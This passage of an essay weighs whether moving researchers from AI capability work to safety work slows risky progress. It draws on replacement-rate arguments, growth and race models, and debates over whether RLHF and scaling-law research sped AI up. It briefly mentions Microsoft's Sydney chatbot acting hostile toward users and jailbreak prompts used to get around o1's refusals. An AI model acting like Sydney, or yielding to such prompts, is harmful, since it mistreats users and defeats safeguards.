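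A departure may also not delay anything. A world-changing system arrives when the first company builds it, so losing a researcher from the company in second place might make no difference. Losing one from the leader could let a less careful rival catch up. Larsen considered this tradeoff the strongest argument against buying time. The essay's answer was that the most safety-conscious companies were probably more than six months ahead, but this was a guess made in 2022. People who leave capability research because they worry about its dangers are also likely to come from the more careful companies, and colleagues who don't share the worry stay behind.

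### How good the mover is

The calculations so far assume the person who moves is average in both jobs. If she is *a* times as productive as the average safety researcher and *b* times as productive as the average capability researcher, the value of her move becomes *a*/*S* + *b*(1 − *r*)/*C*. Suppose she is one of the best capability researchers (*b* = 20) but new to safety (*a* = 0.5). If there are 10,000 capability researchers and nobody replaces her, slowing capability research accounts for 71% of the value of her move, compared with 6% for an average researcher.

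It's hard to say how common such people are. Larsen and colleagues found it plausible that the best alignment researchers are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, and *Reshaping the AI Industry* made a similar claim about AI research in general. Neither essay includes measurements. If these claims are true of capability research, most researchers who leave it barely affect its speed, but a few slow it a lot.

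A researcher who excels in one field may not excel in the other. According to Larsen and colleagues, alignment research especially rewards people who can work with little guidance, invent and formalize new ideas, and tolerate long periods of confusion. They thought knowledge of machine learning helps but did not think it was enough. A new arrival may also need supervision from one of the field's few mentors, so the field would gain less than 1/*S* at first. Someone who has already led a research team could add more than 1/*S* by supervising others.

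Direct work can spread in the same way. Emrik pointed out that a good technical idea makes everyone who learns it a little more efficient, and that this effect takes time to build up. Someone whose idea makes 600 colleagues 1% more productive adds the equivalent of six researchers' work every year. Comparing *m* × *p* with *n* leaves this out, so it undervalues safety research by the people who are best at it.

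The result also depends on the assumption about returns. The critic offered logarithmic returns as a possibility and did not defend it at length. If progress were proportional to headcount, and a year of work counted the same in both fields, the slowdown would be half the value of any move in which the capability researcher is not replaced, regardless of the fields' sizes. By this count, a capability researcher is worth two physicists. The count is reasonable for somebody who cares about the gap between the fields in researcher-years. For somebody who cares about how much safety work gets done before the deadline, the working-time calculation gives the smaller shares in the table, with or without logarithmic returns.

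### Who fills the vacancy?

The charity 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to do good, used to illustrate the idea of a replacement rate with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had not taken the job, another surgeon would probably have saved many of the same patients, so her decision to take it probably saved fewer than 100 lives. A capability researcher with doubts about her work can use the same reasoning to reassure herself that she may as well stay, because someone else would do the work if she resigned.

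80,000 Hours apologized in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) for sometimes presenting replaceability too simply, including as a partial defense of taking harmful jobs. The argument shows that a person's true effect is smaller than it appears, but not how much smaller. If half of the harm would have happened anyway, the person who takes the job still adds the other half. The charity also argued that causing harm can be wrong even if it would have happened anyway. For example, it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do it.

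80,000 Hours listed several reasons why hiring a replacement may not fully make up for a researcher's departure. The employer may find nobody else at the same salary. If it does find someone, that person was not its first choice and may be much worse. The replacement also leaves another job, which has further effects that are hard to trace.

Those further effects matter because a company's replacement rate can be much higher than the rate for capability research as a whole. Suppose a researcher with an output of 10 leaves company A, which hires someone with an output of 9 from company B. Company B hires someone with an output of 8 from a start-up, and the start-up hires a graduate with an output of 5 who would otherwise have gone into advertising. Company A has recovered 90% of the output it lost, but the field's total has fallen from 27 to 22, so the field has recovered only 50%. The formula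 should use the field's rate, which depends on the output of the person who finally enters the field, and she may be far less able than the researcher who left.

A company's hiring policy also affects *r*. If the company has a fixed number of research posts, it will fill the vacancy with the best person on its waiting list, so *r* will be high. If it already hires everyone who meets its standard, it has no waiting list, and a departure leaves it one researcher short. It can also lower its standard or move people from other projects, but either takes time. Replacing one of the few people able to lead a large training effort would probably take longest.

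The formula leaves out replacement on the safety side. Safety fellowships turn away capable applicants for lack of places, so a capability researcher who takes one of those places displaces someone who might have been nearly as good. If the displaced applicant would have produced 80% as much and leaves the field, the first term shrinks by 80%. With 1,000 capability researchers and a replacement rate of 0.8, the move is then worth a fifth of what it would be without replacement on either side, and the slowdown's share is back at 38%. If the displaced applicant takes a job in capabilities instead, the move is worth even less. A move by a senior researcher avoids most of this loss, because safety organizations have trouble filling senior posts.

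### What happens when a field loses a star

No published study measures the replacement rate for leading AI researchers. The closest evidence comes from the life sciences, where economists have studied what happens after eminent scientists die. Deaths are a better test than resignations because scientists may resign when their work or team is already in decline.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examined 112 leading scientists in the United States who died suddenly while still active in research. It compared their coauthors on medical school faculties, an average of 47 per scientist, with similar researchers whose eminent coauthors had not died. After the death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. Across 47 people, that loss equals the output of roughly two to four average coauthors, in addition to the loss of the scientist's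 own future work.

The study examined what the coauthors had lost. Coauthors whose stars had good connections to government funders did not suffer more than others, which counts against the theory that stars mainly help their coauthors get funding. Those who worked on closely related subjects did suffer more, as did those whose stars were more heavily cited. The study concluded that the star had been an "irreplaceable source of ideas". If something similar is true of AI, a company that filled a leading researcher's post within a month could still lose more than her own output, because her former colleagues would also produce less. In that case, *r* in the formula would be negative.

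A later study suggests that a field may recover even if the star's collaborators do not. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked at the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, the stars' collaborators published fewer articles in those subfields, but people who had never worked with the stars published more. An earlier version of the paper put the increase at 8% on average, according to Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015). Many of the newcomers came from other fields and drew on different literature, and their articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The study found little sign that the stars had used their influence over money or journals to keep outsiders away, and outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge them.

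These results suggest that recruiting AI's stars may not slow the field, since a departure could open the way for people with better ideas. However, Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying their results to "big science", such as particle physics, where the need for specialized equipment concentrates a field in a few large teams. In this respect, frontier AI research is more like particle physics than like the work of a typical medical laboratory. A newcomer with an original idea about a protein can often test it with a modest grant, whereas testing an idea about the largest models takes computing power that few organizations have. Newcomers would therefore find it harder to make up for a lost star in AI, unless one of those organizations hired them.

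When a researcher moves to safety, her former collaborators probably also lose less than the 5 to 8% that followed a death, because they keep her code and can often ask her questions, especially if she stays at the same company. The two studies support the distinction between stars and ordinary staff, but they don't show whether *r* for a leading AI researcher is nearer to 0 or to 0.8. With 1,000 capability researchers, the slowdown would be worth 38% of the move at the low value of *r* and 11% at the high one.

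## How do economic models divide researchers between progress and safety?

The calculation for one researcher's move gave equal weight to the safety work gained and the capability progress avoided. Economists who study long-run growth have tried to derive such weights from what people want. In their models, a society divides a limited number of scientists between making people richer and keeping them alive, and changes the division as it grows.

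### Getting richer or living longer

Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, asked how growth changes when technologies can kill people or save them. An earlier draft, Jones (2013), begins with a gamble he calls Russian roulette. Research usually raises consumption by a fraction *g*, but with a small probability π it kills everyone. Let *V* be the value of staying alive, measured as a multiple of current consumption. Research is then worth the risk roughly when

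*g* > *V* × π/(1 − π)

If research adds 2% to consumption and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the gamble is worth taking as long as *V* is below about 20. If *V* rises with wealth, a society that takes the gamble when it is poor will eventually refuse it as it grows richer.

Whether *V* rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number γ. If γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who is twice as rich. If γ is 1 or more, *V* keeps rising with wealth, because another day of life becomes more valuable relative to another purchase.

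Jones's main model lets scientists reduce the danger as well. At any moment, two constraints hold:

*S*₁ + *S*₂ ≤ *S* and *S* + *L* ≤ *N*

Here *S*₁ scientists look for ideas that raise consumption and *S*₂ look for ideas that save lives, such as medicines and seatbelts. *S* is the total number of scientists, *L* the number of other workers and *N* the population. The death rate is δ = *h*^(−β), where *h* is the quantity of life-saving goods each person buys, so a 1% increase in *h* lowers the death rate by β percent.

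In the long run, the best ratio of life-saving scientists to consumption scientists rises and falls with δ × *V*, the value of preventing the remaining deaths. Growth pushes this product down by reducing the death rate, δ, and up by raising the value of each life, *V*.

If γ is 2, β is 0.25, and consumption and life-saving goods per person both double, *V* also roughly doubles while the death rate falls by 16%, so the product of the two rises by 68%. A society with 20% of its scientists working on life-saving ideas should then raise that share to about 30%. If β were 1.5, the same doubling would cut the death rate by 65%, so the product would fall and the best share would drop to about 15%. In general, scientists move towards saving lives only if γ is greater than 1 + β. Otherwise, safety improves so fast that it needs a smaller and smaller share of them.

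Jones thinks the first case is more likely. It requires γ to exceed roughly 1.3, since estimates of β for health spending run from about 0.1 to 0.3. Many studies put γ at 1.5 or more, though some put it below 1. Health accounted for about 7% of American research and development in 1960 and about 25% in 2007. Medical equipment and drugs made up 4% of US patents in 1963 and over 13% in 1999. Jones warns that these figures don't test his model. Health research may have grown simply because health spending did, and the health sector includes cosmetic surgery but excludes safety measures such as fences around swimming pools.

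The shift toward safety slows long-run consumption growth to an average of 56% of the rate it could have reached, across the parameter values Jones considers plausible. Growth in total output doesn't slow, because people buy safety instead.

### When progress creates the danger

Consumption harms nobody in Jones's main model. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, kept the two labor constraints but made consumption the source of the danger. His *S*₁ scientists develop consumption technology, and his *S*₂ scientists develop safety technology, which ranges from locks on nuclear weapons to laboratory protection. The hazard rate, meaning the chance per year of a catastrophe that ends civilization, is

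δ = δ₀ × *C*^ε × *H*^(−β)

*C* is the world's total consumption and *H* is its total output of safety goods. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, β measures how strongly safety goods lower it, and δ₀ is a constant. Aschenbrenner presents this as a formal version of Bostrom's differential technological development.

If society never changes its division of labor, *C* and *H* grow at the same rate. With ε at 0.5 and β at 0.4, the yearly risk rises by 7% each time both double, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. If β is larger than ε, the risk shrinks towards zero even with the division of labor fixed.

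A planner who can change the division compares the two uses of labor. More safety goods are worth βδ*V*, the value of the reduction in risk. More consumption is worth 1 − εδ*V*, the pleasure it gives minus the danger it adds. The best ratio of safety workers to consumption workers is therefore

βδ*V* / (1 − εδ*V*)

and the ratio for scientists depends on the same expression. As people get richer, *V* rises, which increases the top of the fraction and reduces the bottom. With the same exponents as before, raising δ*V* from 0.2 to 1 lifts the share of workers in safety from 8% to 44%. People don't need any special concern for future generations for this to happen. They only need to become rich enough to care more about staying alive than about consuming more.

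For moderate parameter values, the risk rises at first and later falls. Aschenbrenner (2020), the working paper that followed, describes the period of high risk as a possible "time of perils", when people can already destroy themselves but are not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on safety. Faster growth then raises the risk in the short run but improves the odds of long-run survival. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth makes each year more dangerous but leaves fewer dangerous years before society can afford to turn to safety. In the 2019 draft, if risk grows fast enough with the size of the economy and research has sharply diminishing returns, no division of scientists prevents an eventual catastrophe.

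This counts against the premise that slower capability progress lowers risk, because the researchers who make society richer also lead it to pay for safety sooner. But this effect is slow. If average incomes grow by 2% a year, they will be only about 15% higher in 2033, Kidd's central guess for when AI will have human-level general abilities. That is too small a rise to greatly change how people value their lives. Wealth would help in time only if AI itself sped up growth well before it became dangerous.

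According to a comment in the discussion thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman also objected that Aschenbrenner treats existential risk policy as a single decision in which all of humanity weighs consumption against danger. Real governments and companies decide separately, and a country that pays for safety gets only part of the benefit.

### When standing still is dangerous too

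Many models of this tradeoff assume that a society which stops developing technology is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) drop that assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If a dangerous technology already exists, as nuclear weapons do, each year of stagnation carries some risk. Faster development can shorten the period of risk by producing technical solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to pay for safety. The growth rate with the lowest total risk is therefore typically positive and may be high. In an earlier draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) also argue that speeding up all sectors together typically raises the risk only if policy fails badly enough or the acceleration itself is dangerous.

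A passage from the paper, reprinted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), distinguishes state risk from transition risk. State risk builds up with the time spent at a given level of technology, while transition risk comes from the experiments needed to reach the next level. Running the same experiments earlier does not change their total risk, unless hurrying makes each one more dangerous.

The table gives an invented example. At normal speed, the hazards from state risk add up to 0.30 over the whole dangerous period, and the hazards from transition risk add up to 0.15. Doubling the speed halves the state risk, because the period is half as long. It also doubles the transition risk, assuming hurried experiments are more dangerous.

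| Speed of development | State risk | Transition risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.60 | 0.075 | 49% |
| Normal | 0.30 | 0.15 | 36% |
| 1.4 times normal | 0.21 | 0.21 | 35% |
| Double | 0.15 | 0.30 | 36% |
| Four times normal | 0.075 | 0.60 | 49% |

The best speed here is slightly faster than normal, and stopping would eventually make a catastrophe certain. With a smaller state risk, the best speed would be slower but never zero.

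People who want to slow AI down implicitly claim that most of the risk is transition risk and that haste makes it worse. Both claims are plausible for AI, since a company that rushes to train a much stronger model has less time to test it. But neither is true by definition, and some dangers, such as criminals misusing already available models, continue during a pause.

The result is also about the speed of technology as a whole. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* points out that Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as one-dimensional, but a researcher who moves from capabilities to safety changes technology's direction. Faster overall development can be good for survival even if having fewer capability researchers and more safety researchers would be better still.

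### Two companies in a race

Some economists have modeled AI companies as racers that make their decisions separately. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* describes two such models. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' (2026) model, companies choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety, and the model includes a planner's choice for comparison. In Jensen and colleagues' (2023) model, developers buy computing power and split it between safety and performance.

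A small example, not taken from either paper, shows how competition can leave safety short of researchers. Two companies, A and B, each divide ten researchers between speed and safety. A company's chance of finishing first is its share of all the speed researchers. Each safety researcher adds ten percentage points to the chance that the company's system is safe. If the winner's system is safe, the company earns one point for each of its speed researchers, because more speed researchers make a better system, which sells for more. A company earns nothing if its system is unsafe or it finishes second.

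| A's safety researchers | B's safety researchers | A's expected points | B's expected points | Chance of an unsafe system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 4 | 5 | 1.31 | 1.14 | 55% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 60% |

The companies do best together with five safety researchers each. But A can gain by moving one of them to work on speed, because this raises its chance of winning. B then does better by doing the same. They end up with four each, a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing alone. Both are worse off than with five, and the system is more likely to be unsafe.

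Companies A and B are in a zero-sum contest to finish first, since any increase in one's chance of winning reduces the other's by the same amount. But both would benefit if each moved one researcher back to safety, so the division of researchers is not zero-sum.

The companies also ignore harm to everybody else. If an unsafe system does four points of harm to the public, a planner who counted that harm would have each company put seven researchers on safety. An agreement between the companies would add only one of the three missing safety researchers at each. Getting the other two would take regulation, legal liability or executives who care about the public.

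This complicates recruitment from a single company. If A moves a researcher from speed to safety and B does nothing, the chance of an unsafe system falls from 60% to 55%, but A's expected points fall while B's rise. A's managers would have good reason to refuse the move, or to replace the researcher on the speed team. They would have much less reason to resist a rule that applied to both companies.

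The race can also cross borders. Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that even if American companies could agree among themselves, the agreement would fail unless developers in China and elsewhere cooperated.

### How much safety would a planner buy?

Growiec and Prettner mainly asked how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth. They considered transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In their simplest comparison, consumption grows by 1.75% a year if humanity doesn't let such an AI take control. If it does, either everybody dies at once, with probability *p*, or consumption grows much faster forever.

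The table gives the highest *p* the planner would accept if AI raised growth to 30% a year and the planner discounted future well-being by 3% a year. As in Jones's model, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Highest risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a γ of 1.5, which is typical of studies of individuals. When γ is greater than 1, no amount of consumption can raise well-being above a certain limit. In their calibration, people today already enjoy about 99.5% of that limit, so even enormous growth would add less than half a percent, and risking everyone's life for it makes no sense.

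That 99.5% follows from starting the consumption scale at the level where life is worth no more than death. The 0.28% in the table corresponds to people today consuming about 47,000 times that level. If they consume only 100 times that level, the same formula gives 6.2% instead. The planner is still cautious, but the published figure is much less certain than it looks. Growiec and Prettner advise caution because nobody knows whether a person's attitude to financial risk is a good guide to humanity's attitude to extinction.

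They also calculated what the planner would pay to remove the danger, this time with γ at 1, which makes the planner less cautious. The planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction, and about 25% to eliminate a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance fifty years later. They call the underinvestment in safety "colossal", citing estimates that about 400 people worked on AI alignment in 2022 and that about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, when companies were spending billions on capabilities.

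The figures give the value of removing a danger completely, but a funder needs to know how much danger one more researcher would remove. That researcher may add little even if removing the whole danger is worth a great deal. Still, a very small reduction in risk would be valuable. In the same calculation, lowering the chance of immediate extinction by one in a million would be worth about 0.002% of consumption each year, or roughly $390 million a year for the United States alone. The case for spending more is strong if extra research reduces the risk at all and γ is at least 1. It is weaker where the field lacks the mentors to turn money into research.

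In Growiec and Prettner's model, the planner funds safety by giving up consumption. The model doesn't divide researchers between safety and capabilities, so the result supports a larger safety field without implying that its members should come from capability research.

### Rivalry by assumption

Jones's and Aschenbrenner's models assume, through the constraint *S*₁ + *S*₂ ≤ *S*, that time a scientist spends on one kind of research is unavailable for the other. The models therefore can't be evidence that the two kinds of research compete for people.

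Even so, the total number of scientists is not fixed, because the population grows and the other constraint, *S* + *L* ≤ *N*, lets ordinary workers become scientists. In Jones's numerical example, the best share of the population in research rises from around 10% to 28%. Safety can gain scientists during that expansion without an equal loss to consumption research. Jones and Aschenbrenner assume that workers can become scientists immediately, without training or mentors, so their models are a better guide to changes over decades than over the next two or three years.

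Competition for scientists' time also doesn't make moving them between fields zero-sum for society. In both models, new ideas are proportional to the number of scientists raised to a power λ, and a λ below 1 means that scientists partly duplicate one another's work. Suppose 98 scientists work on consumption and 2 on safety, with λ at 0.5, close to the value in Jones's example. Moving two scientists from consumption to safety cuts the flow of new consumption ideas by 1% and raises the flow of safety ideas by 41%. The move benefits society if the added safety ideas are worth more than the lost consumption ideas. The planner keeps moving scientists until the gain from one more move equals the loss, and a move is zero-sum only at that point.

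None of these growth models was fitted to data on AI researchers. Jones compared his model with American health research, and the scientists in Aschenbrenner's model work on every technology in the economy. Growiec and Prettner took their values for growth and risk aversion from the economic literature and used the headcount of alignment researchers only for comparison. The models can show which conditions favor a shift towards safety, but not how many of today's AI researchers should switch.

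Jones and Aschenbrenner also leave out direct spillovers. Each kind of idea builds only on earlier ideas of the same kind, so advances in safety never contribute to consumption research, or vice versa. If safety research also produced useful capabilities, moving a scientist to safety would sacrifice less consumption, but if those capabilities were dangerous, the move would also improve safety less.

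## Does safety research also make AI systems more capable?

Alignment researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known AI safety technique, and companies now use it to turn raw language models into chatbots that people will pay for. This contradicts the growth models' assumption that a new safety idea never helps anyone build a better product. It also means that the talent argument's third premise, that neither kind of work advances the other, is false as stated. It is harder to settle how large the spillover is and whether RLHF is typical of safety research.

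### From backflips to chatbots

Some goals, such as doing a backflip, are easy to recognize but hard to write down as a formula. In 2017 a team at OpenAI taught a simulated figure to do backflips by having people compare pairs of short clips and training the system on their choices. The same method worked on Atari games and simulated robots, with people judging less than 1% of what the system did.

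Developers of chatbots start with a model that has learned to predict the next word of web text. Such a model may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. People therefore write good answers for it to imitate. The model then writes several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that fits those preferences. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

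1/(1 + *e*^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance and a lead of three points a 95% chance. In the last step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The scores only approximate what people want, and a model that pursues them too hard finds answers that score well but are bad.

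People prefer answers that are correct and useful as well as answers that do no harm, so the training rewards both.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano explained why he had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people evaluate its actions and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He expected simple versions to have problems eventually, because people can't easily judge the consequences of a very capable system's actions, and he had in mind better versions in which AI systems would help people judge. But most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so he wanted to get the basic version working first.

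His first attempt with language models, in mid-2017, did not look promising enough to scale up. An OpenAI team under Geoffrey Irving finished the first such project in 2019. Christiano then took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and some of his colleagues left to form a separate group to apply it. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Lambert (2025) calls RLHF "an important technical and storytelling tool" for deploying the latest systems in the introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

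### Would companies have adopted it anyway?

Christiano defended RLHF by arguing that it had made little difference to the speed of AI progress. He said companies could have got nearly the same results by training models to imitate good answers, and that the more valuable the technique became, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it. More generally, he expected safety research to contribute only a small part of capability progress, because safety researchers are few, aren't trying to speed capabilities up, and work in a field where extra people bring diminishing returns.

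The headcounts make the general claim plausible. Suppose each of the 600 technical safety researchers counted in 2025 contributes, as a by-product, a tenth as much to capability progress as an average capability researcher. Together they would contribute as much as 60 capability researchers, or about 6% of all capability progress if 1,000 other people drive it and 0.6% if 10,000 do.

A few contributions may be much larger than the average, though, and Christiano's own may have been one. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, though not among the top ten. He estimated the acceleration at a few tenths of a percent, or a few days (0.3% of four years is a little over four days). If 1,000 people were responsible for capability progress, they contributed a tenth of a percent each on average, so Christiano,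 a safety researcher, sped up capabilities about three times as much as a typical capability researcher. His *k* is not necessarily above 1, because *k* compares the capability progress that results from a person's safety work with what the same person would have achieved in capability research, and he would probably have been far above average there too.

Readers of his post disputed the size of the effect. One thought that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft that added about $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a good deal since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was built for conversation and easy to use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. A version trained only on examples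 of good dialogue, he thought, would have had a very similar effect.

OpenAI had released two models that seemed to offer a test: text-davinci-002, trained to imitate answers that people rated highly, and text-davinci-003, trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano considered the difference modest. But a company also needs its chatbot not to insult customers or say something scandalous, which ordinary accuracy tests may not measure. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, was notorious for its hostility in early 2023, and some readers believed that Microsoft had released it without RLHF. The reader who disagreed with Christiano took this as evidence that imitation alone did not produce a sellable product. Others blamed poor training data, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models trained without RLHF did not. Neither comparison isolates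 the effect of reinforcement learning, because the data may have differed as well.

The two sides ended up closer than they had started, though both were guessing at ChatGPT's effects about two months after its release. The reader estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be a rise of 2 to 5%. Christiano accepted that as possible and guessed that, all things considered, releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. The reader guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because much of the new money would go to companies aiming directly at human-level AI. The reader also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which implies that RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

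Christiano and the reader never agreed on who else would have built it. Christiano said that John Schulman's team had developed ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, would have done this or something equally good. The reader replied that Schulman also had safety motives and might have been talked out of it. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have held back, because Schulman wanted to make useful things. The reader also claimed that the only other capabilities-focused lab to have set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. DeepMind had trained a chatbot called Sparrow with RLHF in 2022, but Irving had moved there from OpenAI by then. As independent evidence, the reader wanted to see an RLHF team with no connection to OpenAI's safety researchers.

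Another reader saw a dilemma for Christiano. If companies would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers achieved nothing by developing it, and if not, they are responsible for its effect on capabilities. Christiano answered that most work in science only makes things happen sooner or in a different way. Safety researchers had used RLHF for years before it mattered commercially, so they may have gained more time from the early start than companies did.

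The wide adoption of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supports each side on one point. Every leading developer adopted RLHF once it had proved useful, which suggests that somebody would have found it or a substitute before long. But companies with little interest in alignment adopted it too, which they would not have done if it made no commercial difference.

### Scaling inside a safety team

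Christiano thought the best argument that safety researchers had sped up AI was that they helped train large language models. RLHF requires a model that can make some sense of what people ask of it, which the models of 2017 could not do. Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values.

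In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the founders of Anthropic, Amodei went further and called RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up". Another founder said the scaling work belonged to the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team believed forecasting AI trends would help people take both the team and safety seriously.

The forecasts were the scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, more computing power and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). OpenAI could use them to predict how good a much larger model would be before paying to train it. Nick Joseph of Anthropic told 80,000 Hours that this early work, much of it by people who later founded Anthropic, "somewhat led to GPT-3", because it gave OpenAI the confidence to train a model that was expensive for its time. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters,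 up from GPT-2's 1.5 billion. According to Hao, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when other researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot.

"The whole reason" is probably too strong. In an interview with Fortune (2023), Amodei said that his group at OpenAI had believed, more than most people there, that models would keep getting better with more computing power, and that the models would need something besides scale. Other OpenAI leaders had their own reasons, including scientific curiosity and the company's public profile. Anthropic's founders are also describing their own past, and their company still holds that safety and scaling belong together.

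Researchers outside safety invented the main ingredients of large language models. Christiano noted that language researchers at Google created the transformer, the design behind these models, and that Alec Radford at OpenAI developed the training method without any link to alignment. OpenAI's safety team contributed evidence that the same approach would work at a far larger scale, and its leader pressed for the money to try. Google had the transformer first, but its leaders refused to pool the company's computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. One of Anthropic's critics guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that safety-minded researchers removed most of the obstacles. That is far more than the weeks of acceleration Christiano attributed to ChatGPT's release, and both estimates rest on little more than judgment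 about what Google would have done.

If the critic is even partly right, the safety work with the largest effect on capabilities was forecasting, which was not meant to improve models. The scaling laws were intended as safety research, but their effect places them among the most important capability research of the decade.

### The alignment tax

RLHF improved products, but safety training can also make a model worse at other things. Askell and colleagues first studied this effect, called the alignment tax, in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score doesn't fall.

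AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, has argued that some alignment techniques make a model both safer and more capable, and that researchers should look for more of them. Its main example is RLHF. GPT-4 was much more useful after RLHF than before it, and Anthropic reported in 2022 that its alignment training had made its large models more capable. AE Studio has a business interest in the claim, since it has also called for governments and industry to fund neglected alignment research, including the kind it does.

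Readers of AE Studio's argument objected that it used the wrong comparison. Turning the raw GPT-4 into an assistant involved training it both to answer questions and to refuse dangerous ones. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained only to be helpful. One reader expected that model to perform at least as well, in which case the refusal training reduced performance and the rest of the training hid the loss.

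Another reader distinguished the average effect of alignment work on usefulness from the extra difficulty of building a safe transformative AI instead of a dangerous one. Alignment work can make AI systems more useful on average even when that extra difficulty is large. For example, a technique might improve every current chatbot but fail on a much more capable system, whose developers would then need years of further work to make it safe. AE Studio accepted the distinction.

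In early 2025 AE Studio listed ten papers as evidence that alignment methods improve performance, but some of them support a weaker conclusion. One, by Lin and colleagues, is about reducing the alignment tax of RLHF, which is the performance a model loses through that training. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), it found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. It is good news that researchers can reduce this loss, but that doesn't mean RLHF makes models perform better than they did before. Other papers on the list, such as one on improving mathematical reasoning through feedback on each step, were already aimed at performance. They show that capability researchers use training on feedback, which is a kind of spillover, but they don't show that safety training makes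 a model better at mathematics.

AE Studio had also cited OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that did four times as well as its predecessor on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals). AE Studio attributed the gain in safety and capability to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning. A reader pointed out that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its published documents that it trained o1 this way.

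*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) directly measures how alignment affects a model's test scores. Its method makes the strength of alignment adjustable, so the same tests can be run on the same model at different settings. The table compares scores at settings of 0 and 2.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, setting 0 | Llama 3.1 8B, setting 2 | Qwen2.5 7B, setting 0 | Qwen2.5 7B, setting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
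| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.8 | 60.0 | 71.4 | 69.3 |
| General knowledge in Chinese (CMMLU) | 47.6 | 48.0 | 81.8 | 80.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 57.0 | 54.7 | 82.2 | 65.5 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 54.3 | 61.1 | 56.4 | 61.1 |

The paper describes the loss of reasoning ability as slight. That is fair for the Llama model, whose knowledge scores rose a little, but Qwen's mathematics score fell by a fifth. Both models got better at avoiding misconceptions. The same alignment method can therefore leave one model's abilities almost unchanged and substantially reduce another's, though both models are small by current standards.

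Reasoning models have drawn new attention to the tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that when Huang and colleagues trained one on two sets of safety examples, the set that made it safer also did more damage to its general abilities. Conversely, Li and colleagues found that training a model on examples of step-by-step reasoning can severely weaken its safety, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*.

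Researchers have since looked for safety training that reduces capability less. Some use safety examples with shorter reasoning, and others freeze the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning while training the rest. *SAVeR$^2$* first teaches a model to reason about safety, then picks training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards the model for answers that a program can check. The method is meant to leave general ability intact. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. The loss of capability seems to vary with the method and the model, so evidence from one technique is a weak basis for conclusions about safety research in general.

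### What safety tests measured in 2024

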